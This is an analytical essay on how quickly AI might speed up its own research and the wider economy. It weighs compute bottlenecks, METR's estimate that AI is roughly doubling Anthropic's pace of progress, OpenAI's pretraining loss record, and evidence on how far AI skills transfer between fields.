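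The comparison with electricity has a similar weakness. Unlike electricity, which couldn't redesign a factory, AI could help redesign a company, and new companies can organise themselves around it from the start. But laws and shared systems are harder to replace. In a 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

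The same guide says that effects will be gradual even if AI's abilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis. Data on adoption could therefore refute it, but benchmark results can't. By July 2026 Narayanan had added that the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, perhaps from AI that improves itself.

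He doubts that self-improvement would automatically lead to superintelligence, because people expect a superintelligence to cure diseases and clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years. This argument confuses achieving superintelligence with seeing its effects. Even the best human scientists have to wait for trials, so the length of trials is a good reason to expect slow cures but little reason to expect superintelligence to come late.

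In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of social change will depend more on people and organisations than on how fast AI improves. They criticise those who point to a bottleneck such as clinical trials without asking how to make drug testing faster, perhaps by doing more of it on computers.

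They link to Amodei's compressed century as an example of a view that often ignores bottlenecks. This is a little unfair, because his essay lists five. They disagree with him more about how far those bottlenecks will ease. Amodei says trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. He expects a drug that works very well to take about a year from start to finish, and notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. If he is right, trials are no longer such a strong example of a delay lasting decades, though faster approval wouldn't help hospitals reorganise any sooner.

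### Some technologies are harder than others

A single estimate of how much the physical world slows AI down may not be very useful, because it would have to cover technologies as different as vaccines and starships. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AIs to take only a year or two to develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that approach the speed of light. Epoch finds it quite plausible that AI will quickly surpass human experts once it automates AI research. But Cotra's forecast also assumes that a lack of skilled workers is the main obstacle to these technologies, and Epoch says almost nobody has checked whether that is true.

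Epoch suggests picking one technology and defining it precisely, such as a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onwards. Researchers would then estimate how long a given number of AIs, with a given speed and equipment, would take to develop it. General measures such as economic output can't replace this estimate, because even if AI raised world output a hundredfold, we still wouldn't know whether anyone could build the probe.

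Such engineering on paper has sometimes succeeded. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch admits that it chose its examples to make the point and that a list of failures might make the record look much worse. Tsiolkovsky's calculation also showed only that space travel was possible, not how long it would take to achieve.

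Because a superintelligence may seem too hard to predict, Epoch starts by estimating how long a billion AIs that only equal top human experts would take to develop a technology. If they could develop nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter AIs surely could too. If the estimate were fifty years, smarter AIs might still find a quicker way, so these studies can make a stronger case that a technology would come soon than that it would come late.

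## Is AI speeding up AI research enough for a runaway?

Epoch's thought experiment starts with a billion AIs that match top human experts. How soon anyone could have such a workforce and whether it would then improve itself much further both depend on the feedback loop inside AI companies. Part of that loop is already running, so researchers can now measure it, but the measurements are rough and the companies keep much of the best data secret.

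### When experiments hold the loop back

AI research needs labour (people or AIs to think of ideas) and experiment compute (chips to test them on). Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can largely make up for a lack of the other, and complements if it can't. Labour and experiment compute are substitutes if good researchers learn as much from ten well-chosen experiments as careless ones learn from a thousand, but complements if every idea has to be tried on thousands of chips, no matter who thought of it.

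The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. When computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more computing per researcher. The inputs are called substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table shows what happens to total research effort if a company gets far more labour but no more chips, assuming the two inputs start with equal weight.

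| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

With σ at 0.5, even a billion extra researchers couldn't double the amount of research. This is the same ceiling as Kording and Marinescu's, but for one company instead of a whole economy.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what σ implies once AI can fully replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, the shortage of chips stops mattering in the long run, and the outcome depends on whether r, the returns to research, is above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort levels off. Software could then run away only if every discovery made the next one so much easier that even a fixed team of human researchers would eventually set off an explosion. Whitfill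 and Wu find that fairly implausible, so whether software can run away depends almost entirely on σ.

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) split their spending between the two from 2014 to 2024. Over this period, wages rose, the price of a calculation fell steeply, and the companies bought much more computing per employee. From 27 yearly observations, they get a σ of 2.58, which means labour and computing are strong substitutes.

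But calculations may be the wrong thing to count, because frontier models have grown so much that an experiment near the size of the latest model needs far more calculations than it used to. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeat the analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford. The cost of these experiments rose faster than the cost of researchers, and the new estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get more experiments.

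So the two models give opposite answers for the same companies and years. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first model were right, allowing for the size of frontier models shouldn't change its estimate, but it changes a great deal. The second model has a worse problem with its data. Nobody had a record of how much computing each company used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one third of what the company used for training. The method looks at changes over time, so getting the fraction wrong would do little harm, but if the true fraction changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate isn't very robust either. When they calculate the cost of computing another way, it falls to 0.89, just below 1, the line between complements and substitutes.

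GovAI also calls the evidence on this bottleneck mixed, and says the main question is whether experiments have to grow along with frontier models. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand tests on the chips that one full-size test would need. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, but small tests may reveal little about what works in ever larger models. Keeping tests at a thousandth of full size wouldn't remove the bottleneck, because the tests would still grow with the models. The bottleneck might go away if an AI kept getting better at learning from small experiments.

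AI seems to be getting better at deciding what to try next in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, cites Anthropic's comparison of Claude with human researchers on such decisions. Claude models from 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Better decisions should mean fewer wasted experiments, but the comparison doesn't show how much computing they would save, or whether an AI could tell from a small test what will work in the next frontier model. GovAI notes that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can do in hours or days.

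The compute available for the final training run could also limit the loop. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past improvements in algorithms help mainly in large models. In an extreme version, better algorithms help only up to a level set by the amount of training compute, and further improvements do nothing until the company gets more chips. A software explosion would then stall however clever the automated researchers were. But researchers may have found such algorithms because their companies were scaling up and had little reason to look for others. If the supply of chips were fixed, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that help without extra compute.

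### How strong is the loop now?

Whitfill and Wu ask about a company whose AI does all the research. Today's AI does only part of it, and Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether that is already enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Making training about 15% more efficient adds roughly one point, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. They also assume that in the long run 15% more research effort makes training about 15% more efficient, because research effort and training efficiency have both roughly tripled each year recently. The loop therefore sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher makes the company's research at least 15% more productive.

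To estimate how much each point has raised productivity, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with Anthropic's first coding agent and scored 16 points lower. At that time, it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

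The answer is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it may describe only the human part of the work. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, four times the labour only doubles research effort, and the gain per point falls to about 4%. But algorithms may be improving faster than threefold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of tenfold for all the methods together. Putting these alternatives into their formula gives the results below. The loop sustains itself at a strength of 1 or more.

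| Yearly improvement in algorithms | What became four times as productive | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | All research effort | 0.56 |
| 3-fold | Labour only | 0.28 |
| 10-fold | All research effort | 1.2 |
| 10-fold | Labour only | 0.59 |

Three of the four estimates are below 1, but the highest is four times the lowest, so a calculation like this can hardly rule out that the loop is already self-sustaining. Each estimate is also an average over the period since early 2025. The value of a point has probably been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

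Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee a long explosion either. AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others. For instance, it can at most double the speed of software that already runs at 50% efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't yet improve hold it back.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he argues that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. That would be a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 on the table's scale, lower than any of the four results. GovAI, like Cunningham and colleagues, thinks the productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, but adds that newer systems are probably getting close.

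### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at the loop so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried it out. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

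METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion also covers only well-specified tasks, where success is fairly easy to define. We can't tell from it whether Anthropic's models were also getting better twice as fast at running a company or planning a clinical trial.

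The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

If METR includes models from all developers, the figure drops from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the first explanation is right, the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9.

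METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it thinks other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is only a forecast, but it is relevant to the argument about experiment compute because METR's staff saw data on this that Whitfill and Wu didn't have.

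Readers can judge the figure of 1.9 for themselves, but they have to take the 80% largely on trust because much of the evidence isn't public. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR admits that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways and that Anthropic's own researchers are also very unsure what to make of it. Even METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

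*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two but called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

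### One acceleration or two?

A new training method can double the pace of AI progress, as seems to have happened once already, so a doubling doesn't have to come from AI doing research.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the best ECI scores started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Developers train these models with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Almost nobody attributed that acceleration to AI helping with research, because coding agents weren't good enough yet. It showed up in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, whose scores began rising about twice as fast only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and nostalgebraist asks why the second case should need a different explanation.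 Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training later.

This explanation fits METR's view that something other than AI helped start the acceleration. It also fits METR's finding that the later change looked smaller when it added other developers, since including OpenAI's models would have that effect if OpenAI had already sped up in 2024. But the explanation leaves out the evidence that Anthropic removed, which is also the basis for METR's 80%. Anthropic's future scores could help distinguish the two explanations. If Anthropic has only caught up with a better training method, its scores should keep rising at the new, steady rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is driving the change, they should rise faster and faster as the AI improves.

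The earlier acceleration may not have been general either. Epoch AI found that the pace of progress doubled on three of four measures but stayed the same on the fourth, which was based on WeirdML V2, a coding test in which models get only five attempts and no external tools. Epoch suggests that developers hadn't aimed their recent training at such conditions.

Part of Anthropic's rise could be a single jump. Someone who looked only at its released models might see one big jump at Mythos, a family of models larger than the earlier Opus family, and no change of pace before or after. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement), thinks METR's data on unreleased models rule out that reading. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a rise 1.63 times as steep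 as before also fits quite well.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of that jump, suggests that it may have come from unusually heavy use of computing. If so, the pace could fall back once computing returned to its trend. METR's finding that training compute doesn't explain the acceleration counts against this, but too few models have come out since Mythos to tell with much confidence whether progress jumped once or has become faster in a lasting way.

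### From twice the pace to ten times the researcher

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

Cotra notes that capabilities depend on training compute as well as software. If each normally supplies half of the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If software normally supplies two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's range is about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

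Better software depends on experiment compute as well as researchers' labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that σ is 1, as in the middle row of the first table, so with the same chips, research effort grows with the square root of labour. Doubling research effort then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

That would be enough to start the acceleration but not to keep it going. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to add more and more labour to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that after several months of this, Anthropic needs about ten times the labour it would have without AI. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't have the same effect, because people in large teams get in each other's way.

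The tenfold figure depends heavily on the square root. If labour counted for two thirds of research and computing for one third, the first step would need only about three to five times as much labour. With the proportions reversed, it would need 8 to 27 times as much. If σ were 0.5, with equal weights, no amount of extra labour could double research effort. So if AI's help has made Anthropic's software improve two or three times as fast, that is evidence against the strictest versions of the compute bottleneck, at least at today's scale.

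Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. Cunningham and colleagues already thought the earlier fourfold figure was too high.

Another estimate is based on how much code engineers write. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless calculates that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but AI could easily write longer code than people do, and some of his colleagues disagree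 with his conclusion. Kwa's figure is a minimum for the spring and Cotra's is a central guess for the autumn, so the two are compatible, but any figure from twofold to twelvefold still seems possible.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met if capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI was contributing much, and automated research is a plausible cause. Cotra reports that Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. She thinks Anthropic has already met it, based on her reading of METR's findings.

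### OpenAI's loss record

Anthropic's index mixes the effects of pretraining with those of everything after it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of pretraining alone.

The record covers 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. It shows each model's loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, on part of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of the models' training. A model reads text one piece at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Its loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct piece. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct piece a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 60% would have a loss of 0.51.

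*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) gets METR's sevenfold figure by fitting two straight lines to these data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, or 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model assigns to the right continuation used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

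The sevenfold figure is so large partly because the earlier rate was so low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. OpenAI's models improved enormously during those years, mostly through reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Overall progress was therefore fast even while loss fell slowly, so a sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls is not evidence that overall progress has sped up sevenfold.

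The bend in the line could also have an explanation that doesn't involve AI speeding up research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI is widely thought to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The line bends at almost exactly that date. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then trained a few larger models on chips it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks anyone with a more dramatic explanation should have to show that it is a better one.

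Over the four years to November 2026, the two fitted lines show a total fall in loss of about 0.19, or just under 0.05 a year. If delayed work explains the whole bend, OpenAI's real long-run rate may be something like 0.05 a year, and the loss should soon start falling more slowly than its current 0.156 a year. If it keeps falling at 0.156 a year through 2027, the backlog will be a poor explanation. Pachocki expects no such slowdown, and thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

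The bend might also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it may not have corrected for that. This could distort the early part of the record, but the change came too early to explain a bend in 2026.

gw's explanation is about one company's history, so other companies' records are a good way to test it. A similar bend at a company that had never put off its pretraining would suggest a wider cause. On 4 December Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and he was answering Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits to the loss and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.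 Anthropic's loss has fallen over time too, but every explanation predicts a fall, and only the timing and size of any bend could help to choose between them. Kaplan also stresses that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica adds that, in Anthropic's view, a limit on loss would encourage companies to get more from reinforcement learning instead.

Even if loss really did start falling faster, that wouldn't show that AI was the cause. OpenAI uses AI heavily in its research. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 statement that the share of research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. But much of that growth came after the February bend, and the loss record doesn't separate the AI's work from the staff's.

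### How a weak loop can double the pace

Naam's conclusion and METR's are compatible. A loop far too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a good deal, enough to account for a doubling, while people and chips keep pushing it along. Similarly, a nuclear reactor with k below 1 can't keep a reaction going alone, but it multiplies the neutrons from an outside source.

If the loop has a strength of 0.5, a 1% improvement made by people and new chips leads to a further 0.5% through AI's contribution to research, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. A loop of strength k multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − k) in the long run. At 0.5, progress is permanently twice as fast, but it would slow down if the company stopped adding people and chips.

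By this calculation, Naam's strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would make progress only 11% to 25% faster. METR's central figures imply stronger feedback. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace about 1.7-fold, which requires a strength of about 0.42. The loop would then be 2.4 times too weak for a runaway, instead of 5 to 10 times. If we use the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers and keep the 80%, the strength is about 0.24, not far above the top of Naam's range. And if nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic merely got the benefits of reasoning training late, METR's data may be consistent with Naam's range.

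So the new evidence probably casts more doubt on the size of Naam's shortfall than on his basic claim. None of METR's published figures shows that AI could keep speeding up its own development if the supply of people and chips stopped growing. These calculations also assume that the effects have had time to appear in full. After only a year they may not have, so the loop could be stronger than it looks. It could also be weaker, because some of the speed-up may be a one-off gain from giving every researcher a coding agent.

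The formula also shows why a loop below the threshold isn't very reassuring. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the pace by about an eighth, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it, from five times the original pace to ten. A strength of 0.9 would produce a decade of progress in a year without a runaway as Cunningham and colleagues define it. The strength will also change as AI takes over more of the work, so we can't use today's value to predict what will happen once AI does all of it. METR seems to have been surprised by how fast the strength was changing. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

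Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models as researchers, which could narrow the range considerably without giving away the companies' methods. They could find no public figures for the last category, which should grow fastest if the loop is getting stronger.

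## Do skills learnt in a data centre carry over to other work?

At first, a feedback loop inside an AI company would only make AI better at AI research. Reed expects such an AI to be poor at jobs it has never practised. Tom Davidson of Forethought answered this kind of argument in September 2026. He agrees that an AI trained during a software explosion would know little about most jobs, but he expects the explosion to produce a very efficient way of learning, which AI could use to pick up those jobs quickly.

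### A network and the method that trained it

Davidson thinks critics who say that AI generalises badly are right about trained networks but wrong about learning algorithms. A learning algorithm is the training procedure, and a trained network is the set of numbers it produces. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but if developers run AlphaZero's procedure again on Go, they get a master of Go. Davidson also cites the transformer, the network design behind language models, which engineers developed for text but which turned out to work for images, sound and robot control. His other example is human learning, which evolution shaped for hunting on the savannah, yet people use it for string theory.

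These examples are weaker evidence than he needs, because only the human one shows sample efficiency carrying over to new fields. Developers could use the transformer for images because they had an enormous number of images to train it on, and AlphaZero had to play a huge number of games of Go. The procedure transferred in both cases, but it didn't need any less data.

Davidson sees four ways for AI to match human sample efficiency. Developers could find better methods of training from scratch, get AI to learn more from its context (the text available to it while it works), have AI generate practice data from a few real examples, or find a new approach. He is unsure about the first, because it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved so far. Reed is more doubtful, and cites the view of researchers Anson Ho and Beren Millidge that most of the apparent progress in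 algorithms came from better data.

Reed also told Transformer that automated researchers would probably be bad at finding new approaches. A little evidence supports him. In *When AI Designs AI* (2026), AI agents designed methods for six machine-learning tasks. Of 72 attempts with different set-ups, ten matched or beat the best human method, and eight of those were on the same task. But these agents worked on well-studied problems where people had already found good methods, and a software explosion would by definition involve automated researchers much better than these agents.

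### Running out of human examples

Davidson discusses each of Bradley's three kinds of data shortage. He doesn't expect a shortage of quantity to hold back a software explosion, because better software gets the same ability from less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

The quality of training data is harder to improve. Paying experts for demonstrations, as OpenAI has reportedly done with former investment bankers, can raise it only to the level of the best human work, which Davidson calls the human-quality ceiling. To go beyond that, AI has to use scarce computing power to think at length and produce better examples than any it has seen. He thinks this is slower than copying experts but possible, because it is easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it.

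The shortage of coverage leads to what he calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs that use it. If AI invents a replacement, none of that material will exist yet. A few papers by the AI itself won't help much while it still needs many examples to learn anything well. So an AI that matches people at today's research might fall behind them again on techniques it invented. It could catch up by writing a large and varied library about each new technique, or by getting better at learning from a few examples.

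Davidson thinks these problems will slow the explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because the handicap is about the same at every stage. Suppose three successive steps would have taken 6, 4 and 2.7 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 9, 6 and 4 months, and progress still accelerates. But if the handicap grows, so that the steps take 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 times as long, each takes about 9 months and progress doesn't accelerate. A constant handicap is plausible for the paradigm tax, since every new technique starts without a library, but it is closer to a guess for data quality. Davidson would be surprised if the two problems together more than doubled the length of the explosion.

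He is less confident about the period before it. He says reinforcement learning still seems to generalise poorly, and that companies may have to build practice data for most parts of AI research before they can automate it. He therefore concedes a lot to Reed about when an explosion could start, but not about how far it would reach.

### A thousand people with cameras

Even a very efficient learner would need something to learn from. Davidson imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head-mounted cameras. Within four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience of every job. Skills specific to one post would take longer to learn, since AI would have to shadow the only person who has them.

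He worries more about whether companies would hand over their data. Many would fear helping their competitors, and AI companies now usually promise business customers never to train on their data. He expects AI companies to offer more than the data is worth to its owner, or to train a private version for each customer. He guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of the explosion.

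The four-month figure is optimistic in one respect, because pooling experience doesn't shorten the wait for results. Many decisions that managers make in spring won't have succeeded or failed by summer. Peter McIntyre, the supplier of training environments whom Transformer interviewed, also says that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current methods to use. Davidson assumes much better methods, so this is a stronger objection to using such recordings now than to using them later.

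### Choosing between learners

Davidson proposes a way round Reed's objection that automated researchers need varied real problems to choose between learning algorithms. Researchers would develop a learner on some digital tasks, such as code and mathematics, then test it on very different ones, such as the online game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and an awkward government IT system, along with a few physical tasks. They would repeat this until they found a learner that did well on all of them. Davidson thinks a learner that can adapt to such different digital tasks can probably also adapt to work outside the data centre. Evolution produced humans who can learn string theory without any such testing.

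This seems a good answer to the objection that a data centre lacks variety. It deals less well with the problem of slow feedback, because most digital tasks can be restarted at will and scored within hours. A learner might excel at all of them and still do badly when the result of a decision arrives a year later and has several possible causes. Reed credits the blogger Scott Alexander with the point that the only real way to test whether an AI has got better at running restaurants is to open one. The company wouldn't need to open many restaurants, but it would have to wait for them to succeed or fail.

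### Where a computer can check the answer

AI has improved fastest at tasks whose answers can be checked exactly. One example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch had revised the problems in the meantime, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the revision probably explains little of the rise.

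Two months later, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

No human expert could have demonstrated that proof, because nobody had one. So in mathematics, AI has already passed Davidson's human-quality ceiling, using a proof checker instead of a teacher. To judge whether it can do the same without a checker, we need to know how much training in one field improves a model's performance in another.

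### What reinforcement learning carries over

*Breaking Barriers* (2025) examined models whose reinforcement learning used only mathematics, code or both. On average, they improved by 11.08% on mathematics and 5.82% on code, but did 0.27% worse in fields that depend heavily on knowledge. Training in those fields, however, helped with mathematics and code.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is more favourable to training on mathematics. It calculates a guaranteed minimum for a model's accuracy. Training on mathematics raised this minimum in every other field tested, with the largest gain, 25.9 points, in general reasoning. Training on other fields did little to raise the minimum for mathematics, and training on database queries lowered it by 4 points. Both papers can be right if training on mathematics improves a model's reasoning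 in other fields but doesn't teach it the facts they require, such as which drugs interact.

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison that varied only the training questions and the kind of reward. Each run trained the same small model on 5,000 questions. Training on competition mathematics, with a reward for each correct answer, raised the model's score on a set of short programming tasks from 58.5% to 82.9%, although hardly any of the questions involved programming. It also raised the model's win rate in one test of open-ended conversation from 4.3% to 29.9%. Training on open-ended requests, with a second model scoring the replies, raised that win rate to 61.2% and improved programming and most kinds of mathematics about as much as the mathematics training did.

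Training on mathematics improved the model's performance on tasks with no single right answer, but only about half as much as training on those tasks directly. Language models also judged the replies, so "better conversation" here means replies that another model rated higher. Most of the gains in mathematics and code came from the first 1,000 questions. That suggests the training largely drew out abilities the model already had from reading, which falls short of giving it superhuman ability in a new field.

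Working habits seem to carry over too. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained a model on 363 long office tasks involving things like spreadsheets, calendars and files. None of the tasks was software engineering, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real programs, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The trained model tested its repairs in 73% of attempts, up from 38%, and added about a quarter as much code as before. Checking your work is useful in most jobs, so this skill ought to transfer.

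The gain was much larger on tasks similar to those used in training, at 17.5 points on held-out office tasks against 5.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Mehta and colleagues did only one full training run, and the model had imitated 3,000 good attempts by another model before the reinforcement learning, so it is unclear which stage produced the transfer.

This evidence counts against a strict version of Reed's view, that a model gets good only at what it practises, but it gives little support to a strong version of the opposite view. Skills do transfer between fields, but so far the gain from transfer is smaller than the gain from practising the work itself, and it is smallest where the work depends on facts.

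### Learning an unfamiliar game

Davidson's argument depends more on how quickly AI can learn something new than on how far a trained skill carries over. People still need far less data than language models to learn from scratch. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), even systems built to learn from as much text as a child encounters rarely match those trained on more.

A model that has already had extensive training learns much faster than one that starts from scratch. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models with 32 people who learnt unfamiliar video games inside a brain scanner. Nobody told the players the rules, and the objects were plain coloured squares. Most of the models needed about as many steps as people did to win a level for the first time, while two AI systems that learnt each game from scratch needed orders of magnitude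 more. The reasoning models had some help from a general description of how such games work. They also made worse use of a win than people did. On a second attempt, smaller models often replayed the exact route that had won, even after they had described a shorter one. People solved 75% of the levels, and the best model solved 65%.

Newer models do better. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents and students on 20 text games whose hidden rules often defy common sense. In one, a player wins promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch. Each game had 21 to 30 student players. The best student in each game reached a peak score of 84.3 on average, against 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 81.8 for the older Opus 5 running inside Anthropic's coding tool. That comparison favours people because it uses only the best student in each game. The top five students averaged 75.1, so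 the best AI agents now learn these games better than most of the students did. When scores are averaged over all attempts instead of taken from the best one, the agents beat even the top students, by about 61 to 54.

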